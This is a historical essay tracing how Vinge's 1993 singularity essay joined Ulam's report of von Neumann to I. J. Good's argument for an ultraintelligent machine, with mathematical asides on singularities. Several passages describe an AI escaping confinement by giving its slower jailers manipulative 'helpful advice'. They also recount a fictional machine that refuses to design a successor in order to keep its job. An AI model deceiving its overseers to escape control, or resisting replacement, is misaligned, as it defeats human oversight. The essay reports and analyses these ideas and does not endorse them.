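# How Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay joined I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine to von Neumann's "singularity"

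## Vinge's 1993 essay and the two quotations it joined

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence arises and existing models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge used the phrase in this sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and forecast that the event would happen within the next few decades. To show the idea's history, he quoted a sentence that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958 about a conversation with John von Neumann, followed by lines from 1965 in which I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that designs better machines. Later writers on artificial intelligence have often repeated the two quotations together as forerunners of one idea.

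Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University who left teaching in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He made his name in science fiction with *True Names* (1981), a novella with an early version of cyberspace, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award. Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in *John von Neumann* (1958) that he had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years. Von Neumann (1903–1957), born in Budapest, worked on set theory, quantum theory, game theory and electronic computing. Good was a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, according to a book on superintelligence on the reading platform Bookmate. In 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according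 to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on March 30 and 31, 1993. The organisers, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at Lewis, wanted a place for ideas too speculative for ordinary project work. The foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), places the meeting at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, as does Herb Schilling's *Announcement and CFP* (1992). The agency's catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), lists the Lewis centre instead, probably by mistake. Schilling billed Vinge as a mathematician and science fiction writer. The organisers invited him because of this double career, as they had chosen keynote speakers with major contributions in two different fields. The stated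 purpose of the meeting was to stimulate thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. Vinge spoke on the first day and said that the human era would probably end sooner than that.

### The argument of the essay

Vinge begins with four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the natural human intellect.

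The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady improvement, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, another keynote speaker. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023. As of December 2026, the window between the two dates has four years left.

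Vinge considers the event drastic because it is a runaway process. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. He compares this to evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation out in the world. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Developments that people had thought were a million years away might arrive in the next century.

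In the panel discussion, Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, asked how an intelligent being can design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. According to NASA's printed transcript, Vinge conceded that it can't, if designing something means understanding it as well as one understands a cabinet one has built. But he said the developers of the largest computer systems were already working differently. They let their existing tools generate partial solutions, culled the results, and did more of whatever worked. He added that parents also create beings they largely don't understand. This is a reasonable answer to Landis, but it leaves open whether each round of improvement would come faster than the last, which the runaway also requires.

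Vinge allows that the singularity may never happen. He mentions Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine intelligence, and reports on a workshop that the company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that hardware might therefore fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If they were right, Vinge writes, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

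Vinge thinks that if the singularity can happen, it will. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality who sat on the same panel, suspected that computers would cooperate unless people programmed competition into them. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be those whose creators had a motive to make them competitive.

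Vinge also does not believe that confinement would work. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years devising "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free, while the jailers waited about five minutes. His argument works only if the jailers act on advice they can't fully check, and he does not discuss how much careful examination could help them.

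The prisoner is also the easy case because it has only what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking at high speed. He also expects that built-in rules like those Isaac Asimov imagined for his robots, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted machines.

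His other path to superhumanity is intelligence amplification, which means improving people's abilities through computers, networks and interfaces. He thinks this is much easier than AI because it starts from minds that already work. He proposes teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better tools for artists, portable network access and direct links from nerves to silicon, and he suggests that the Internet may bring on the singularity before anything else on his list. He had hoped to find this path clearly safer but admits that he did not, because amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with an evolutionary inheritance of "fang and talon".

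### The passage with the pair

The two quotations come early in the essay, straight after the account of the runaway. Vinge calls this event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He predicts that it will loom larger over human affairs as it approaches, until the notion becomes commonplace, and then turns to the people who had already noticed it.

Vinge writes that in the 1950s "there were very few who saw it". His evidence is a single sentence that he introduces as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann. It describes a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seem to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life as we know it could not continue. (In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that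 it approaches no limit, finite or infinite.) The word "saw" implies that there was something to see, so a reader who accepts Vinge's sentence has already half accepted that the singularity was there to be noticed in the 1950s.

Vinge then takes much of this back. He says von Neumann "even uses the term singularity" but appears to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. He adds in brackets that, for him, superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed. By that standard, von Neumann did not see "it" at all. He and Vinge share only the word and the idea of a break beyond which life cannot go on as before. Vinge's only source for von Neumann's use of the word is Ulam.

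Vinge next quotes Good to support his claim that in the 1960s "there was recognition of some of the implications of superhuman intelligence". Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good argues that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. After an ellipsis, Vinge includes Good's forecast that someone will more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Vinge doesn't comment on this forecast, though by his own he would have been surprised if the machine had arrived in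 the seven years left in the century.

Vinge writes that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but complains that he did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people. This seems to answer Good's remark about docility, and Vinge returns to the subject when he describes Drexler's confined machines as Good's ultraintelligent machine with a dose of caution.

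In Vinge's account, Good described superhuman intelligence and the runaway that would follow, but only von Neumann used the word "singularity", and he was not referring to superhuman intelligence. Neither quotation states Vinge's thesis, though someone who reads them together can easily conclude that it had been stated by 1965.

Vinge writes that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" through the '60s, '70s and '80s, and he cites four works. Two are his own, the story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) and a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The other two are a tale that the physicist Hannes Alfvén published under a pen name and Greg Bear's "Blood Music". Three of the four are fiction, and Vinge suggests that science fiction writers perhaps felt the first concrete impact. He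 writes that those who seriously tried to work out what technology might do ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future.

Each decade has its entry, and the wording moves from a few people who saw it to a recognition that spreads. The essay's next paragraph continues the series into the 1990s and the two decades after. Ulam was writing a memorial of a friend for fellow mathematicians, and Good was writing a chapter of nearly sixty pages for a volume on advances in computing. Vinge does not claim that Good had read Ulam, and the essay connects the two texts only by their dates. But because they appear under successive decades, they read as two stages of one recognition, with Vinge's own work as a slightly later stage. Readers can easily mistake this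 chronological order for evidence that one text influenced the next.

Vinge's argument doesn't depend on the two quotations. He bases the forecast on hardware and the runaway on a comparison with evolution, and both would be just as strong without them. The quotations suggest that two eminent mathematicians had the same idea before him. How much this supports Vinge depends on whether it was the same idea, and for von Neumann, Vinge himself gives the reason to doubt it. Good has the larger part in the essay as a whole. Vinge twice brings up Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, but he doesn't mention Ulam or von Neumann again.

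### Missing names, and how to trace a quotation

Vinge's essay does not mention or cite Samuel Butler, Alan Turing or Norbert Wiener, whom later lists of early warnings include. Butler, an English novelist, suggested in 1863 that machines would succeed humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Turing said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to correct them. Turing is the most surprising omission, because Vinge found very few people in the 1950s who foresaw the singularity, and Turing was discussing machines cleverer than people, the element Vinge found lacking in von Neumann. Butler would also have fitted, since Vinge takes his example of a law against thinking machines from Frank Herbert's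 novel *Dune*, although Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) had already described a country that destroyed its machines out of fear of them.

The source list makes the gaps less surprising. Nine of its thirty entries are works of fiction. Only one entry, Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), is older than Ulam's memoir, which is the only entry from the 1950s. Vinge was evidently not surveying the literature on machine intelligence, and he may well have known authors he had no reason to cite.

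Vinge used the Ulam and Good passages as precursor quotations, which are older passages that a writer quotes to show that someone had already seen a later idea. A writer can take such a quotation from the original or from an intermediary, a later text that already quotes it. Either way, the result may look the same on the page, including the original author's name and date.

Markers, meaning wordings, errors or citation forms that occur in one version of a text, can show that a later writer copied that version. In both the proceedings and the copy on his university's server, Vinge's essay quotes Good's definition with a doubled word, "any any man". Its source list gives the title of Ulam's memoir as "Tribute to John von Neumann", but the printed title is "John von Neumann 1903–1957". A later writer who repeats the doubled word very probably copied Vinge, or someone who copied him. The altered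 title is weaker evidence, because two people could independently describe a memorial as a tribute. The absence of markers proves little, because anyone may correct a slip while copying.

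## What Ulam wrote about von Neumann in 1958

Von Neumann died on February 8, 1957, and the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam for an article about his life and work. On December 30 Ulam sent a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. In the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), which the institute's archives keep with the typescript, Ulam calls the article a tentative first draft written in haste to meet a deadline. Oppenheimer answered on January 9 that he "would not change a word". The editors of the society's *Bulletin* received the article on February 8, 1958.

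### The paragraph on page 5

The sentence Vinge quotes comes from Ulam's portrait of von Neumann's character, which precedes the survey of his mathematics. In the surrounding paragraphs Ulam describes his friend's love of gossip, his skill at chairing committees and his lack of confidence in his own intuition. Ulam begins the paragraph Vinge quotes from by noting that von Neumann knew mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards. Von Neumann once worried that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quotes him as saying that "the interests of humanity may change" and that people may lose their present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things.

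The sentence about the conversation follows without any transition. It ends the paragraph, and the next one is about von Neumann's sense of humour.

Ulam mentions neither machines nor intelligence in this paragraph. Three pages later he describes von Neumann's work on electronic computing, the theory of automata and the nervous system, but he does not bring up the conversation there. On page 5, the sentence about the conversation seems to continue the worry that if technology changes people's lives enough, they may stop caring about what mathematicians value. Vinge's readers see that sentence without the one before it, so they have no reason to read it this way.

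### Whose word it was

Vinge calls the sentence a paraphrase, which doesn't fit well with his claim that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". If Ulam was paraphrasing, the word may be his rather than von Neumann's.

Ulam's sentence about the singularity is looser than a paraphrase of von Neumann. Its subject is a conversation, and Ulam doesn't name the speakers, though the setting implies von Neumann and probably Ulam himself. He gives no date or place. He puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence before, and again on the next page for a joke about applied mathematics, but he uses none for the singularity. The tense also points slightly towards Ulam as the source of the phrase. A writer reporting someone else's remark would normally write that progress "gave" the appearance of approaching a singularity, but Ulam wrote "gives", as if this were his own view of the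 world. This is weak evidence, since he was writing quickly and English was not his first language.

The typescript already has the sentence exactly as the *Bulletin* printed it, although Ulam revised the text around it. On page 6 of the memoir he uses another mathematical figure of speech, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". In the typescript he had written "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French name for the same procedure. Ulam was evidently choosing these words himself, so he could describe history in the language of complex analysis without help from von Neumann.

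But von Neumann had the same habit. Directly after the singularity sentence, Ulam recalls that von Neumann commented, often ironically, on "historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation". A remark about an essential singularity in the history of the race would be a good example. Perhaps Ulam turned to humour because he had just remembered such a remark, but this is guesswork.

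Ulam wrote the word "singularity" in 1957, and it is reasonable to infer that he and von Neumann had discussed the idea. But we can't tell from the memoir whether von Neumann used the word himself. Later writers have often credited him with coining it anyway. *Forbes* printed a shortened version of Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and dated it 1958, but von Neumann was already dead by then, as Smith pointed out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*.

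### Essential singularities and blow-up

Ulam and von Neumann would both have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder stresses in Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), though most readers probably take "essential" in its ordinary sense of "fundamental". The term comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These have a real and an imaginary part, and mathematicians picture them as points on a plane.

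A singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. In *Complex Analysis Notes*, lecture notes from Columbia University, Lee classifies isolated singularities by the negative powers in the function's Laurent series, which expresses the function near the point as a sum of powers. If the series has no negative powers, the singularity is removable, and filling in a single value repairs the function. If it has a finite number of them, the point is a pole, and the function's size goes to infinity as you approach it from any direction. If it has infinitely many, the singularity is essential.

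Lee's example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, where the series runs 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) and so on without end. How the function behaves near zero depends on the direction of approach:

- From the positive side it grows without bound. At z = 0.1 it equals e^10, or about 22,000, and at z = 0.01 it is a number with 44 digits before the decimal point.
- From the negative side it tends to zero. At z = −0.1 it is already down to about 0.00005.
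- Along the imaginary axis it neither grows nor shrinks. Its modulus, meaning its distance from zero, is always exactly 1, while its value runs round a circle faster and faster.

The function therefore has no limit at zero, not even infinity. Lee proves a much stronger result, the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem. In any region around an essential singularity, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every complex number. Someone who knew only that z was very near zero would have no idea of the function's value, whereas near a pole they would at least know that it was enormous.

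Ulam's phrase about "ever accelerating" progress suggests what mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. The standard example is the equation dx/dt = x², in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to its square. Starting from x = 1 at t = 0, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). It "explodes" as t approaches 1, in the words of SOWISO's *Ordinary differential equations*. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1. The quantity reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99.

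Ordinary exponential growth never does this. If dx/dt = x, then x doubles about every 0.69 units of time and stays finite at every date. NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a handout for a course on differential equations, gives the general rule that linear equations, such as this one, do not allow blow-up. An exponential curve has no special date, because with a suitable choice of scale it can look about to become vertical at any point.

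This matters for Vinge's argument because he describes the singularity as "an exponential runaway". In the mathematical sense, an exponential runaway never reaches a singular point. A series of machines that each design the next might reach one, but only if the design times shrink fast enough. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, each is still faster than the one before, so this also counts as "ever accelerating", but the total time grows without limit.

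The function 1/(1 − t) has a pole at t = 1. If Ulam chose the word "essential" carefully, he meant something more than growth without limit. The function e^(1/(1 − t)) would suit his sentence, because it grows even faster as t approaches 1 and has an essential singularity there. Just past t = 1, its value is close to zero and starts rising again.

| Time t | Exponential growth, e^t | Blow-up at a pole, 1/(1 − t) | Essential singularity, e^(1/(1 − t)) |
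|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |
| 1 | 2.7 | no value | no value |

There is no sign that Ulam had a formula in mind, but von Neumann certainly knew about equations whose solutions break down. Ulam writes that turbulence fascinated von Neumann in the mid-1930s, and that from the start of the Second World War he worked on shocks and the equations of fluid flow.

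A quantity in the real world cannot become infinite, so blow-up is, according to the NYU handout, a sign that the equation stops being an accurate model some time before the critical date. Vinge similarly defined the singularity as a point where existing models fail. In a September 2005 talk, he explained his mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

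### Analytic continuation and the limits of prediction

Ulam may have meant that the future beyond the singularity was unpredictable. His remark about analytic continuation on the next page gives some reason to think so. In complex analysis, an analytic function's values on a small patch determine its values everywhere it can be extended, and analytic continuation is the procedure of extending it outwards from that patch. This is a good metaphor for how von Neumann forecast, since he knew long stretches of history in minute detail and extended the pattern into the future. A singularity is a point through which such an extension can't pass. If Ulam had the same picture in mind on page 5, he was describing a point at which even von Neumann's way of forecasting would fail. Ulam's verb also fits this reading, since mathematicians speak of "continuing" a function and he writes that human affairs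 could not "continue".

Hossenfelder also takes the phrase to mean a breakdown of predictability, but her mathematical argument has mistakes. She says that the function e^(−1/x) and all its derivatives go to zero as x goes to zero, and concludes that the function has neither a Taylor nor a Laurent series there. They go to zero only from the positive side, and the function does have a Laurent series, whose infinitely many negative powers make the singularity essential.

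Her example can still support a better argument. A quantity could be exactly zero until t = 0 and follow e^(−1/t) afterwards. The curve is smooth, and all its derivatives are zero at t = 0. Even exact measurements of its past could not distinguish it from a quantity that stays at zero forever. Prediction does fail here, but this quantity doesn't change at all before t = 0, whereas Ulam describes a past that keeps accelerating.

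The reading has other difficulties. A mathematician can continue e^(1/z) from one side of zero to the other by going around zero in the complex plane, so the metaphor works only because time is a line and offers no such route. Ulam also applies "analytic continuation" to political and military forecasts, and he says nothing there about technology. On page 5 he writes that human affairs as we know them could not continue. That is a claim about human affairs, not about anyone's ability to foresee them, since a forecaster might be quite certain of what would replace them.

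The reading is plausible for what Ulam meant, because the two expressions come from the same branch of mathematics and appear a few paragraphs apart. It is much weaker evidence about von Neumann. The wording on page 6 is Ulam's own, and if it explains the wording on page 5, that wording is a little more likely to be his as well.

Ulam also reports that von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were mostly "amazingly correct". After 1945 von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, possibly because he relied too much on game theory. The calamity von Neumann expected was at least one possible break in human affairs that had nothing to do with intelligent machines.

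### What von Neumann feared in 1955

Von Neumann set out his fears in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay published in the business magazine *Fortune* in June 1955, about twenty months before his death. He argued that technological progress had entered a "rapidly maturing crisis" because the Earth was too small for it. The essay was part of a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, writing in The Free Press, singles it out as the one that departed from the series' cheerful tone.

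Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution made large operations faster, but that human reaction times and habits still set how long most things took. People therefore mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, and armies, markets and states grew accordingly. This worked as long as there was more territory to expand into, and by the 1950s there was hardly any left. In war, a minor invention in nuclear weapons could now be decisive before anyone had time to devise a defence. He thought that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

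Von Neumann then described the technologies he expected by 1980 or soon after. Energy might become as free as air within a few decades. Governments might control the climate, for instance by spreading coloured matter on ice fields to melt them, and might use the same methods as weapons. He also discussed automation at some length. The largest machines of the day contained up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and ran for long periods with only a few errors per day or week. He was sure they would take over much industrial control and economic planning, and he called progress in this field "explosive". He did not suggest anywhere in the essay that such machines would think, outdo people or design their own successors.

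Several of von Neumann's own passages do resemble Ulam's sentence. He wrote that technological evolution "is still accelerating", and that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end. Smaller technological changes than those he expected had already transformed politics and society unpredictably, and most first guesses about these transformations had been wrong. He also anticipated one of Vinge's arguments when he wrote that banning a dangerous technology would not work, partly because whoever broke the ban would gain a military advantage, and partly because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. "For progress there is no cure", he concluded, and the only safety lay in good judgement from day to day.

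The end of the essay is milder than Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann thought that humanity had passed similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through", given patience, flexibility and intelligence. Perhaps he was gloomier with friends than in a business magazine. Ananyo Bhattacharya reports in a biographical extract on Literary Hub, *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, that shortly after Hiroshima von Neumann suggested, only half joking, that supernovae were advanced civilisations that had destroyed themselves. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, so the essay can't show what von Neumann said in it. It does show that in his last years accelerating technology made him think mainly of war and a planet with no room to spare.

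### The case for calling him a forerunner

Vinge cautioned that von Neumann appeared to be "thinking of normal progress". He seems to have based this on Ulam's sentence alone, since his essay's source list does not include the *Fortune* article. The article supports his reading, most clearly where von Neumann takes human reaction times as fixed. Vinge's runaway begins when machines invent at their own speed, so human reaction times no longer set the pace.

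But Vinge's alternative, the glut of unabsorbed riches, is too mild. Von Neumann wrote that the world could no longer absorb faster progress by spreading it over a larger area. He expected this to cause dangerous instability and possibly a war that destroyed whole nations, so progress that is "normal" in Vinge's sense can still end human affairs as we know them.

By 2005 Vinge was keeping the two ideas further apart. In a talk that September, he listed changes to compare with the singularity, including inventions such as fire, agriculture and the printing press, the origin of life, and the rise of humans among the animals, which he thought was perhaps the closest. He also listed the notion that technical progress might become incomprehensibly complex and rapid, and cited Ulam's memoir for it. He was now treating the conversation as something to compare with the singularity rather than as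 an early mention of it. Vinge added the word "incomprehensibly" himself, since Ulam wrote nothing about whether anyone could understand the changes. In the talk's list of references, Vinge still described the memoir as von Neumann using the term "singularity".

The case for von Neumann as a forerunner of Vinge's full thesis must rest on other evidence, mainly his work on computers. According to Bhattacharya, he proved in a 1948 lecture that information-processing machines could, under certain circumstances, reproduce, grow and evolve. In "Defense in Atomic War", he estimated that overall computing capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years. Vinge's forecast relies on the same kind of trend, but von Neumann was discussing the calculation of missile trajectories. Also, a quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, so it never reaches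 a singular point.

A story from early 1945 sounds more like Vinge. According to The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021), von Neumann, exhausted by his work on the atom bomb, told his wife Klári, who was one of the first people to program computers, that the computer would one day be more important than the bomb and potentially more dangerous. Kakaes quotes him as telling her that they were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history", and adds that, by her account, computers scared him most. Like the singularity remark, this fear is reported from someone else's memory, and neither account explains what he thought computers would do. He may have meant that they would make better bombs possible.

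Writers on von Neumann's ideas have mostly been generous in crediting him. Bhattacharya credits him with coining "singularity" in the conversation with Ulam, and observes that people still debate whether the change would be for better or worse. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, credits both men. He takes their "original sense" to be an event that could not be predicted from anything before it, and suggests that "singularity" might be another name for doomsday. In support, he quotes Ulam as writing that human affairs "could not continue", with an ellipsis where Ulam had "as we know them". The omission matters a lot because Ulam described the end of a way of life, which might include the end of the species but doesn't have to.

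Von Neumann anticipated the idea that accelerating technology leads to a break in history whose outcome nobody can foresee. There is no good evidence that he expected the break to come from machines more intelligent than people, which was the essential point for Vinge. The *Fortune* essay does not use the word "singularity", but it is better evidence that he anticipated the idea than Ulam's often-quoted sentence, because von Neumann wrote the essay himself.

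## What Good wrote in 1965 and what Vinge quoted

Von Neumann's remark survives only in Ulam's account, but Good published his own argument, so anyone can compare Vinge's use of it with the original. It appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), on pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Good based the paper on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

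Good opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He never really argues for this. He later says that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that such machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men", but he doesn't say which danger is so urgent that people can't survive it without help. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat supposes that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. War at least is a reasonable guess, since Good later described the sentence as his words "during the Cold War".

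### A theory of the brain

Most of the paper is about how brains handle meaning and recall. Good thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. The longest section, about twenty of the fifty-odd pages before the references, deals with cell assemblies. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a concept corresponds to activity in a large group of nerve cells, which he called an assembly. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that several assemblies share and that can stay active after a whole assembly has stopped firing.

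In this scheme, a person's current thought is the assembly that is fully active. Thoughts from the last ten seconds or so remain as active subassemblies. These slightly excite closely associated assemblies, which become more likely than others to fire next, and so one thought brings another to mind.

Good uses the theory to explain what meaning is, physically. When someone hears a statement, a sequence of assemblies fires, and the meaning of the statement for that person lies in the subassemblies that remain active afterwards. Two statements have nearly the same meaning if they leave similar sets behind. He also offers a formula. For any assembly A that might fire next, he compares its probability after the person hears the statement S with its probability after the person hears that S is false:

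log [P(A | S) / P(A | not S)]

His full version also takes account of the person's preceding thoughts and frame of mind. Together, the values for every possible A are his first approximation to the meaning of S. Suppose hearing "it is raining" makes the thought of an umbrella eight times as likely as hearing "it is not raining". The value for that thought is then log 8, or 3 in base 2. The negation of S has the same values with the opposite sign.

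Good argued that brains store meanings rather than sentences because meanings require fewer links. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, each link between two propositions would correspond to 100 × 100 pairs of sentences, so a brain that stored sentences would need ten thousand times as many links. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to face the same problem and solve it in much the same way. He pictured the machine as an artificial neural network with an enormous number of units working in parallel, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn language from an instructor through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

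Vinge quotes none of this. The theory is about how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine, and the argument he does quote doesn't depend on it because that argument is about what would happen afterwards. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The argument step by step

Good's argument takes up the first three sentences of the paper's second section:

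1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

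The third step is nearly sound. If people could build the first machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. But Good defines the machine by comparing it with any one person, and a large team would probably have built it. The machine might be a better designer than each engineer on the team but a worse one than all of them together. This gap in the argument is small, because Good wrote "far surpass" in his definition and because several such machines could also work as a team.

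The fourth step is much weaker, because the first three don't guarantee that improvements will keep coming quickly enough for a runaway. Good knew this part of the argument was uncertain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he also called the explosive development unquestionable, but then discussed a possible ceiling on machine intelligence. He thought it "odds on" that there was none. If there was one, he expected the main hope of explosive progress to be people specially bred for genius, who might find a way past the ceiling. He did not repeat this caveat alongside the argument in 1965.

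Good also had to show that a machine as clever as a person would soon lead to a much cleverer one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gives no basis for this figure in the paper. In the 1962 essay he had reasoned from biology. He argued that the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage.

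Another objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. The explosion could still happen this way, but Good was conceding that the machine might act in its own interest, which makes the proviso in the fifth step more important.

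The proviso is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before they knew how to make it docile. Barrat takes this to mean that Good did not believe people would work out how to control it themselves. That is a fair reading, but Good doesn't explain what would make the machine docile in the first place.

### Vinge's extract beside the original

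Vinge quotes four sentences from Good. The first three are the argument, which is on page 33 according to Good's list of contents. The fourth, the forecast for the twentieth century, follows one short sentence at the start of the Conclusions, which begin on page 78, so it is almost certainly on that page. The quotation therefore joins two passages about forty-five pages apart.

| Place in the passage | Good's text | Vinge's 1993 text | Does Vinge mark the change? |
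|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "any man" | "any any man" | No, a slip |
| After "left far behind" | Three references | Nothing | No |
| After the docility proviso | Two sentences on science fiction, then the body of the paper | An ellipsis | Yes |
| Before the forecast | A statement that the conclusions are mostly opinion | Nothing | Yes, by the same ellipsis |
| End of the forecast | A reason, then a sentence on how society will change | A full stop | No |

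The missing references don't affect the argument, but they matter considerably to the history because all three are to Good's own earlier work. Writers often drop references from a quotation, and a later printing, Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, has a bracketed note in place of these three. The first is a review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines. In the review, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior if it "could do its own programming", a sentence now in the online quotation collection *recursive self-improvement*. The second is a lecture published in 1959, and the third is the essay of 1962.

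Two of the three date from the 1950s, when, according to Vinge, very few people "saw it". The 1951 sentence only partly anticipates the argument, because it describes a threshold rather than a runaway process. The 1959 lecture, which Good published a year after Ulam's memoir of von Neumann, contains the whole idea, including the word "explosion". As the references show, Vinge's sequence of decades works only because it includes Good at a late stage in his thinking.

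Straight after the proviso, Good says it is curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and adds that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. Leaving this out doesn't change the argument either, but it is surprising because Vinge suggests a few lines later that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the impact of the coming change. Good, a statistician, had said something similar nearly thirty years before. The remark also shows that Good did not think he was the first to see the point, though he thought other scientists had mostly failed to discuss it.

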